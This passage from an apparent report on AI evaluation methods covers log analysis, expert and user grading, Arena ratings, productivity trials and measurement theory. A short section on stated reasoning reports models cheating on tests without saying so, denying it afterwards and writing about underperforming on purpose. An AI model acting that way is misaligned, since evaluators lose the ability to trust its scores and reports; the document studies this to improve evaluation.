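In this run, the scanner labelled only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs "hypothesising", compared with 56 "reflecting". The agent may rarely have come up with ideas, or the scanner may have missed ideas that came up during other work, because it assigned only one main label to each output. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that a missing label is weak evidence that a behaviour was absent.

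Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times and gave the same label each time for 81.7% of them. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but they may not be valid, because the agent that produced the outputs was built on the same model and may have the same blind spots.

Long logs also give analysts more freedom to choose the judge, the categories, the length of each passage and the statistical method, and several reasonable combinations may lead to different conclusions. Transect records these choices so that others can inspect them, but it can't make up for a lack of runs.

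### Stated reasoning as evidence

The model's written reasoning in a log sometimes helps explain why the agent acted as it did, though it can look like a fuller explanation than it is. If a model writes that it will look for a published answer and then does so, the plan probably influenced the action. In a few logs, models have written about underperforming on purpose.

A lack of such remarks is much weaker evidence. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that counted as cheating, because the model determines how much it writes before each step. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When the reasoning did address whether an action would be cheating, the models sometimes took the action anyway.

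Evaluators can't rule out cheating by asking the model afterwards. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so a denial isn't necessarily a lie.

The record of actions is better evidence if it is complete and the agent cannot change it. METR's collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains no case in which an agent successfully erased evidence from its logs. This is reassuring about the known incidents, but a successful erasure would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

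Even a complete record of actions does not prove why an agent succeeded. An agent may open a file containing the answer and then solve the problem without using it. To find out whether the file mattered, evaluators can remove it and run the task again several times. If the success rate stays the same, the agent probably didn't need the file. If it drops sharply, the original score depended on a shortcut that users may not have.

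## Human assessment: experts, users and controlled trials

Logs can show how an agent produced a report, but someone still has to judge whether the report is good. Evaluators usually rely on people for this, and also use human judgements to check language-model judges. But people overlook mistakes, favour familiar styles and disagree with each other, so evaluators need to validate human judgement as they would any other instrument. An expert grading a legal memo can make different errors from a user voting for the better of two answers, or a programmer estimating how much time an AI tool saved.

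### How experts grade

Blinding graders to who or what produced the work is meant to keep their opinion of AI or of a particular company from affecting the mark, but it rarely works completely. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI systems' work with human work, and removed the models' names from the files. But OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Editing out these clues would have changed the work that the experts were supposed to grade. Evaluators can still check the blinding by asking graders to guess the source of each piece. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked.

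A rubric makes marks more consistent, but it can leave out qualities that matter. GDPval's graders instead ranked whole pieces of work and explained their choices in writing, which let them consider layout, style and relevance. But two graders may prefer different pieces because they care about different things, and readers can't tell this from the ranking alone.

Graders also need the right kind of expertise. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI recruited further experts from the same occupations to grade the results. For some work, graders also need to know the specific project. A good Python programmer can tell whether a patch fixes a bug, but has to know the project to judge whether the patch follows its conventions.

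### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Parker Whitfill and three colleagues relied on such people in METR's study of patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for their projects. They were not told whether a patch came from a person or a model. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable.

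To measure how strict the maintainers were, the researchers also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. In the study, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the rejected ones were close.

To allow for this strictness, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

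The adjustment is a special case of the correction for a judge's errors. If the projects were right to accept the human patches the first time, 68% is the maintainers' sensitivity. Dividing by it gives the true rate only if maintainers never accept a bad patch (100% specificity). If they accepted one bad patch in ten, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to a true rate of 41%, not 50%. They probably rarely accept bad patches, since in a small additional check of patches that had failed the tests, they accepted a patch for only 1 of 27 bugs. The small sample of human patches is a larger source of uncertainty. With only 47 patches, the 95% interval for the 68% is about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

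Some rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the bug. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models could do. The models are also old now, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study is still good evidence that a test score can overstate how much code is ready to use, and at least one newer benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, has adopted the stricter standard. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reports that it tests whether a maintainer would accept the change as it stands.

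### Comparing AI with professionals

GDPval extends expert grading to 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. Its public part has 220 tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours each on average. An expert from the occupation reads the request and any reference files, then ranks unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. In the original study, each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, or 1,980 comparisons per model. Since a comparison took more than an hour on average, grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

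In 2025, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* put the best result at roughly 74%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI has since moved to a harder successor, GDPval v2, which uses longer projects from fields such as consulting and finance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. GDPval v2 is internal, so outsiders can't examine its tasks or grades.

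GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files, and they exclude work that involves talking to other people or using a company's own software. These scores therefore don't show that a model can do 85% of a professional's job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble identifying the information it needed.

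A win rate also treats a narrow loss and a disastrous one alike. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often judged its work usable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29% of the ratings, they judged it bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic cases, about 3% of all ratings, included work that contained a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

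### When experts disagree

Two GDPval experts who graded the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Picking winners at random would give 50% agreement, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, each comparison therefore tends to provide less information, and evaluators need more graders to detect the same difference.

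Adding graders helps if disagreements come from carelessness or fatigue. If each grader is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. But if one accountant values caution and another values brevity, neither has made a mistake, and a majority vote only shows which standard is more common among the graders. Evaluators can then define the standard more precisely or report how the experts split.

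Another common method is adjudication, in which a senior expert reads the graders' reasons and settles the disagreement. This is useful when a task needs a single answer, such as whether a contract is valid. But it can make the result look more certain than it is, so evaluators should report how often the graders agreed before adjudication.

### When the work is too hard to check

Graders can agree with each other and still all miss the same error. In GDPval, an expert grading a task for the first time spent an average of 109 minutes on work that took a professional 404 minutes to produce. In that time, a grader can easily see whether a slide looks professional but may not find a wrong formula deep in a spreadsheet. Presentation also affects the scores. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that mostly told it to check its formatting, its win rate rose by 5 points.

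Evaluators can measure how much their graders miss by planting errors in some of the work. If graders find 12 of 20 planted errors, they probably overlook about 40% of similar real ones. They miss more than this estimate suggests if the system's own errors are subtler than the planted ones, which becomes more likely as systems improve.

Replacing an expert's impression with something easier to verify also helps. A reviewer can rerun a statistical analysis, look up every source in a legal brief, or break a long argument into steps and give each one to a different specialist. Reviewers can judge some work by its results, as when a chemist synthesises a molecule that a system designed. The results of a business strategy may take years to arrive and depend on much besides the strategy, so a claim that a system gives better strategic advice than any available expert is very hard to support with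 expert grades.

### How votes become ratings

Experts are too expensive to grade millions of everyday conversations, so some evaluators ask users instead. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, software turns users' votes between anonymous models into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The probability that users prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

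P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. This formula is the Rasch model with an opponent's strength in place of an item's difficulty.

A small lead in the ratings means little to an individual user. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings from GDPval-AA v2, a version of the professional test that also uses Elo. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 12 points, which corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons, while Sol leads GPT-5.5 by 254 points, or 81%. A small lead can also arise by chance, since after 1,000 direct votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error of the difference in their ratings is about 11 points.

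A single rating also assumes that preferences are consistent. If users prefer A to B and B to C, the formula predicts an even stronger preference for A over C. But A might be better at programming and C at poetry, so their order would depend on what users ask. Users also vote for the answer they like, which may not be correct.

### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. It reported that these companies could test many unreleased models privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third combined. That data would help a company train its models to win votes.

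Choosing the best of many results can raise a rating through luck alone. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena's operators replied that private testing was open to all developers and helped them learn which models people prefer. They also objected that the paper's simulation treated the variants as equally good, when some are better than others. Fresh votes on the chosen variant would remove the effect of luck, and if it still came out ahead, users really would prefer it. But testing more variants also gives a company more chances to find a style that wins votes without making the answers more accurate or useful.

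A rating may also belong to a model that the public can't use. When Meta announced Llama 4, it cited a high Arena rating for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released for download ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

### Ratings that follow expectations

Users' opinions of a model can also depend on what they have heard about it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues randomly assigned 162 people to work with one of six older GPT and Claude models (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, July 2026). Each person first read a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might therefore believe it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent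 humorous acronyms.

Before using the models, people who had read an inflated description of their model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, and the descriptions had no detectable effect on it.

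People's opinions of a model rose or fell according to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it. The quality of their work did not predict the change, but this result is less certain than it looks. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.30), whose scores correlated no better with each other. Such noisy grades can hide a real relationship, although they were good enough to show that the stronger models produced better work.

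Morabito and colleagues conclude that evaluations based on users' opinions should hide the model's identity or measure users' expectations. The experiment is most relevant to customer surveys and ratings inside a product, where users know which model they are using. Arena hides the names until after the vote, which removes much of this effect, but some users may recognise a model by its style.

### What randomisation adds

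Grades and votes don't show whether people get more done with an AI system than without it. If developers who use AI finish more tasks than those who don't, they may be better developers or have easier work. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use the system, or for which tasks. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that access to the system caused it.

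Records of output can't replace this comparison. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long engineers would have needed to produce their code without AI. It treats the time apparently saved as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

METR's trial of early 2025 is the best-known randomised trial in software development. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks, lasting two hours on average, in large projects they had worked on for about five years. The developers first described each task and predicted how long it would take. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. This order matters because AI might otherwise have changed what they counted as a task. When allowed AI,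 they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate of AI's effect on completion time | Change |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Developers' prediction | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Result from recorded times | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the increase in time was 2% to 39%. The trial had weaknesses: the developers recorded their own times and knew when they were using AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed, but they could not rule out every effect of the experiment itself. The slowdown is now a historical result about older tools and developers who knew their projects unusually well. The developers' mistaken beliefs matter more today, because they show that people can use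 a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

Reports of this kind are still common. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group studied, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. In October, Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which was studying the company's progress, considered the polls very weak evidence. The employees had put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

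### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that the 10 developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

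Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Randomisation can't correct for this, because it only makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If developers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 7%.

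The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people drop out. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their recorded times hard to interpret. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial provides only very weak evidence of how much.

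Several other designs would reduce the selection problem, but each has a drawback. Researchers could pay more for a shorter trial. They could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join if they faced weeks without AI. They could also set the tasks themselves. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial of GitHub Copilot that took this approach, asking programmers to write a web server as quickly as possible. Copilot cut the time by 56%, but Becker and colleagues point out that the task was very simple, unlike most software work, and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data.

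### How much AI helps a novice

Experienced developers may gain little from a system that would greatly help a beginner. Becker and colleagues cite several studies in which less experienced workers gained the most from AI. Safety researchers study novices to find out whether a system would help an untrained person do something dangerous, such as make a biological weapon. They usually give novices a harmless task that requires similar skills, and randomly assign them to work with the AI system or with only ordinary resources such as a search engine. The difference in performance between the two groups is called uplift. Becker and colleagues describe the results of such research up to early 2025 as mixed.

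These trials need many participants. Suppose 30% of novices succeed with AI and 20% succeed without it. With 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference is about ±17 points, so the trial could not distinguish a substantial benefit from none. The trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that finds no significant uplift may therefore just have been too small.

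A common objection is that uplift measures the person and the system together. A novice may ask the wrong question, ignore good advice or fail to notice bad advice, and then low uplift is weak evidence about the system's knowledge. The same system will also seem less helpful if the comparison group has an excellent textbook. The human part can be large. In GDPval, GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than professionals did. But if a professional reviews its work and redoes the task whenever the work isn't better than a human's, the calculated gain in speed is only about 12%, because reviewing and redoing take so long.

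Many claims are about the combination of user and system. A hospital wants to know how well its nurses will do with an assistant, and a government wants to know what an untrained attacker could achieve with one. The objection is much stronger when evaluators use low uplift to claim that a system lacks dangerous knowledge, or when they apply results from novices to experts. Evaluators can separate the two contributions by adding a group in which the system works alone and another in which experienced users work with it. If the system succeeds alone but novices fail with it, the problem is in how they use it, and better instructions or a more autonomous agent could fix that without any change to the model.

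## Whether an AI system can be an object of measurement

Benchmarks, language-model judges, log scanners and controlled trials all produce numbers that people usually call measurements of what an AI system can do. Metrology, the science of measurement, uses the word more strictly. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines the field's standard terms. It was produced by JCGM (2012), a joint committee of eight international organisations. JCGM assumes that the same basic principles of measurement hold in physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering, but it does not list psychology. People have long disputed whether psychologists really measure abilities, and the same dispute applies to AI evaluation.

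### Terms from measurement science

Measurement starts with an object, such as a steel rod, and one of its properties. The property is a quantity if it has a size that people can express as a number and a reference. The reference is usually a unit, such as the metre, but it can also be a procedure or a sample of material. The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. An earlier edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology called it the quantity "subject to measurement". The commentary *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* says the new wording requires analysts to think clearly about what they are going to measure and to state it at the start of any publication.

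According to JCGM's entry for *measurand*, specifying a measurand requires a description of the object's state as well as the kind of quantity. Influence quantities are other conditions that may distort the reading without changing the measurand. In an example from JCGM's entry for *influence quantity*, the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod is an influence quantity, but the temperature of the rod can be part of the measurand, because rods expand when they warm up. When evaluators test a coding agent, a slow network that makes the grading software time out is an influence quantity. The token budget can be part of the measurand, as in "the share of tasks solved with 2 million tokens".

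To calibrate an instrument, people compare its readings with standards of known value and use the comparison to interpret later readings. A result is traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. A grocer's scale, for example, is traceable to the definition of the kilogram through a series of increasingly accurate weights. Every link adds some uncertainty, so a complete result includes the range of values that the measured quantity could reasonably have.

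Part of that range comes from the definition. For example, a slightly oval coin has no single diameter, however good the ruler. JCGM calls the resulting uncertainty definitional uncertainty and treats it as the practical minimum for any measurement of a given measurand. "GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified" has a large definitional uncertainty, since Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points. Naming the scaffold in the definition would narrow that range, which more runs would not do.

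Measuring a capability in this sense requires a definite object, a stable property of that object, a quantity for the numbers to represent, and a standard that evaluators share.

### A definite object

Voudouris and colleagues distinguish four layers of an AI product: the bare model, the model with its instructions and safety filters, the model in interaction with users, and the full product with search tools and fact-checkers. These layers have different dispositions. For example, a bare model may be able to write dangerous instructions that the full product never shows to anyone.

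Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box. If someone drops the box and the glass survives, they have tested the glass and the box together. The glass is still fragile and a harder knock could break it, so safety evaluators need to know both how fragile the glass is and how much force the box absorbs. A company choosing a customer-service product may need to test only the combination.

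Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define a language model narrowly, as the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives each possible next token a score. They treat the prompt, the temperature, the filters and even the software that splits text into tokens as background conditions, because evaluators vary them when they test a model. A feature that stays the same in every evaluation can reasonably count as part of the model. Further training produces a new model, and so can a sufficiently complex scaffold. On this view, a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability to write dangerous instructions and lacks only the ability to do so in that product.

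An AI system can be a real object of measurement even if evaluators choose where to draw its boundary. Ordinary measurement involves similar choices. A ship has one weight with its cargo and another without it. Both are real, and evaluators only have to state which one they are reporting. A more serious problem in practice is that companies often keep their scaffolding secret, so an outsider who uses a model through a chat window cannot tell which layer produced a result.

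The object may also change without notice, because a provider can update the model behind a product while keeping the name. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update. The model had started to format its code differently, and the grading method could not handle the new format. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) raises a more general problem. Measurement traditionally assumes that a property stays fairly stable during measurement, but some AI systems keep learning.

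A quantity that changes can still be measured if each measurement specifies what was measured and when. One of JCGM's examples, from laboratory medicine, is the concentration of sodium in the blood plasma of "a given person at a given time". AI evaluators can likewise report the exact version and the date. Identifying the version is easy for a model with downloadable weights, since anyone can check that two copies of a file are identical. For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, evaluators can repeat a fixed set of tasks at the beginning and end of a study. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, something has changed. Matching results are weaker evidence that the model is the same, because an update may have affected only other tasks.

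### A stable property

If the object is definite, it still needs a property that the test reveals. Voudouris and colleagues argue that capabilities are dispositions. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. An AI system can be capable of solving difficult equations that nobody ever gives it. On their account, a disposition has three features:

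- **A causal basis.** Properties of the object and its circumstances jointly cause the behaviour. For the glass, these are its material and the force of the blow. For the AI system, they are its parameters and architecture and the features of the problem.
- **Degrees.** One glass can be slightly fragile and another very fragile.
- **Comparability.** It makes sense to call one glass more fragile than another even if nobody has ever tested them in the same way.

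Voudouris and colleagues write the quantity to be estimated as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v, such as a correct answer, given the features of the situation (π) and the hidden properties of the system (θ). To measure a capability, evaluators keep the system fixed and vary the features that make the task demanding. To measure a propensity, such as a tendency to deceive, they also keep the system fixed but vary incentives, such as whether the user seems to be in urgent need or whether anyone is watching.

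For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the number of digits and how often a digit carries over. Suppose a system solves 95% of four-step problems, 50% of nine-step problems and 5% of fourteen-step problems. With no change in the system or in how its success depends on the number of steps, it would score 72.5% on a benchmark divided equally between four-step and nine-step problems, and 27.5% on one divided equally between nine-step and fourteen-step problems.

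Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark score to a cup of tea with a "temperature" of 62.5% because nobody has calibrated the benchmark's problems, or the makeshift indicators used on the tea, against the property of interest. Neither result can therefore be used to predict what would happen outside the tested range.

Researchers can use this approach without understanding a model's internal workings, just as people can find out how much force breaks a glass without studying its molecules. But they need a good guess about which features matter, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which features of mathematical problems make them hard for language models.

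Their method still depends partly on the choice of items. A success rate for nine-step problems is an average over everything the evaluators left out of π, such as the wording and the subject of the story. If the system solves nearly all nine-step problems about money and few about trains, the 50% depends on the mix of subjects. Fragility has the same problem, since a glass may survive a blow to its base that would have shattered the rim. Engineers fix the angle of the blow or vary it systematically. Evaluators can do the same and report how much success varies among problems with equal demands. A small variation would be good evidence that they have found the right features. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings suggest partial success so far, since the ratings predicted results less well on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks.

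Voudouris and colleagues also hope to learn about tasks that are too dangerous to test. Evaluators might infer a system's ability to plan a cyberattack from harmless tasks with similar demands, much as engineers can estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. But engineers have well-tested theories of how materials behave under stress. In AI, two curves could fit the results from harmless tasks equally well and give very different predictions for the dangerous ones. The extrapolation is only a hypothesis until evaluators have checked such predictions in areas where testing is safe.

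### What it means for a model to try

In Harding and Sharadin's philosophical definition of capability, a model can do something if there are circumstances in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", meaning whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They require trying because they don't think reliable success under some conditions is enough for an ability. A man who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries will classify them all correctly, but he can't detect forgeries. Similarly, a model that has memorised a test will pass it even if it lacks the ability being tested.

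Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, in a sense that does not imply it has intentions. The model's output should change when the relevant part of the question changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant parts do. Suppose a model answers "57" to the question "What is 23 + 34?" If it is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question would fail the test, although its answer to the original question is correct.

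Evaluators then discard the outputs that weren't attempts and calculate the success rate for the rest. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and correctly answers 63 of the other 70, its ordinary score is 63%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Separating attempts from successes also helps to explain how training models on people's preferences reduces harmful outputs. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly makes a model less likely to try to write hate speech, and has little effect on whether it would succeed if it tried. Their evidence is that clever prompts or a little more training can bring the behaviour back.

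The definition has a problem if the training works so well that no prompt could ever make the model try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would no longer call it able. Philosophers know the same problem from human cases, such as a dancer who dances well but becomes clumsy as soon as she tries to. Harding and Sharadin suggest repairing the definition by asking whether some action actually available to the model would lead to success.

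Their test can also misclassify incompetence as a lack of effort. A model that is bad at addition might answer "60" to both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34. Because the answer doesn't change when the question does, the test would discard both failures and overstate the model's ability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries only on a narrow range of questions. Evaluators should also report how many outputs they discarded and why, and include the ordinary score alongside the adjusted one.

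The two accounts lead to different comparisons between models. Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to test each model under the conditions that suit it best, even if this means using different prompts. Voudouris and colleagues want to compare how systems respond to the same range of conditions. The first method is better for finding out what a model could do when experts use it, while the second gives a better idea of how it will perform under the conditions that ordinary users create.

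### Order, differences and ratios

A property can be real and stable without being the kind of thing that numbers fully describe. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far people can change the numbers without losing information. Perrier applies the classification to AI:

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that lose nothing | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Membership of a group | Any new labels | Type of model architecture |
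| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Position on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | A new unit and zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit | An ability estimate from item response theory |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | A new unit | Training time or energy use |

A number's scale of measurement depends on what the number represents. A system that solves 80 of 100 tasks has solved twice as many as one that solves 40, but when the two scores are used to measure capability, they may show only which system is more capable.

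The representational theory of measurement, which Perrier recommends as one foundation for AI evaluation, specifies what must be true of objects before numbers can represent them. Lengths can form a ratio scale because two rods laid end to end have a combined length equal to the sum of their lengths. Capabilities do not add in any similar way. For example, two copies of a model that can each solve six-step problems do not make a system that can solve twelve-step problems.

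It may not even be possible to rank all AI systems by capability. A complete ranking requires that, of any two systems, one is at least as capable as the other, and that if A is at least as capable as B and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. In AISI's tests, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, so neither model in such a pair is at least as capable as the other on every task. Perrier suggests using partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, or several scales instead of one.

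In the 1990s, the Australian psychologist Joel Michell made a more radical objection to the measurement of mental abilities. Whether an ability comes in amounts, and not just in an order, is an empirical question, and he argued that psychologists had assumed the answer without testing it. He thought Stevens had made this assumption easier by defining measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, since almost any scoring system does that. AI evaluators who publish a "reasoning score" without checking what kind of scale it is on are open to the same criticism.

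Additive conjoint measurement, which Perrier also mentions, can test the assumption without laying objects end to end. It examines how two factors, here the system and the demands of the task, jointly affect a result. If the order of the results meets certain conditions, both factors can be measured on interval scales. One condition is that a system that does better than another at one level of demand must not do worse at any other level. If one system is better at easy problems and the other at hard ones, no single scale of this kind fits them both.

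Defenders of the Rasch model see it as a version of this idea that allows for chance, and take a good fit to the data as evidence that ability is a quantity. Michell pointed out that if every system solved all the items below its level and none above it, the results would reveal only an order. Oddly, then, the model can estimate distances between levels of ability only because systems are inconsistent. A defender can reply that inconsistency is real and matters to users, and that the model's units describe it correctly because one extra unit of ability always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. But the scale then measures the odds of success on certain items, which is less than most people mean by an amount of intelligence.

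### Does "twice as capable" mean anything?

Suppose one system can multiply two six-digit numbers correctly half the time, and another can do the same with twelve-digit numbers. The second is twice as capable measured in digits, but four times as capable measured in single-digit multiplications, because the school method takes 36 of them for two six-digit numbers and 144 for two twelve-digit numbers. Both ratios are true of the tasks, but neither is the correct ratio for "multiplication ability" unless there is a reason to prefer one of the units.

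Statistical models can hide this choice. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* reports each capability as a natural logarithm, so a difference of 0.69 between two systems means that one has twice the underlying value of the other. These estimates depend on how the model combines abilities. In one version, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, while in others the weakest ability counts for more. Interpreting the factor of two requires evidence about which version describes real work.

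Many claims about capability only require ranking systems. A ranking is enough to choose the better of two products, or to show that a system is more capable than one that regulators have already judged risky. Claims about rates, such as "it repairs 70% of these bugs", don't need a scale of capability either, because they only require counting successes. The claim that progress has accelerated requires more than a ranking, because it compares the sizes of differences in capability.

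Knowing only the order of the levels is also not enough to average them. Suppose experts rate system A at level 3 in both mathematics and law, and system B at level 1 in mathematics and level 4 in law. A has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the levels express only an order, the experts could just as well have called the top level 6 instead of 4, which would put B ahead with an average of 3.5. Any index that averages such ratings relies on the assumption that the steps between levels are equal, or on a decision to treat them as equal.

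JCGM does not exclude properties of this kind from measurement. It counts Rockwell hardness as an ordinal quantity. A technician measures it by pressing a hard point into steel under a set load and converting the depth of the dent into a number. The test procedure defines the number, and engineers know from experience how that number relates to the steel's other properties. Steel with a hardness of 60 is not twice as hard as steel with a hardness of 30, but the numbers are useful because laboratories follow the same procedure closely. A benchmark could meet that standard even if Michell's question remained open.

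### How thermometers and the theory of heat developed together

The history of temperature shows how scientists can improve on an ordinal scale. Voudouris and colleagues take this example from *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang. The earliest instruments showed only whether something had become warmer or colder. Scientists then marked two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and divided the distance between them equally. This method assumed that the liquid in the tube expands evenly, but mercury and alcohol expand differently. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer with the same fixed points reads about 44.

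To find out which liquid expands evenly, scientists seemed to need the true temperature, which only a thermometer could give them. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without a theory of heat by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when they contained air at different densities. This ruled out mercury as the standard for precise work, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. Physicists could use the new definition to correct the gas thermometers that had helped them develop it.

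Many early scientists believed that heat was a fluid. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that AI evaluators can begin with wrong theories too, provided they state their assumptions clearly enough for others to correct them. Evaluators could run a version of Regnault's check by writing two arithmetic tests with the same range of steps and digits but different wording and answer formats, then seeing whether each system gets the same curve on both.

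Some parts of AI evaluation are less developed than early temperature measurement was. Most early instruments agreed on which of two things was hotter. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks mostly rank models alike, but that benchmarks of bias often don't, so a scale for bias would be premature. Thermometry also had a natural fixed point, because ice melts at nearly the same temperature everywhere. A task that is hard for one generation of models may be trivial for the next, so fixed points for AI have to come from features of the tasks, such as the number of steps.

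### A shared standard

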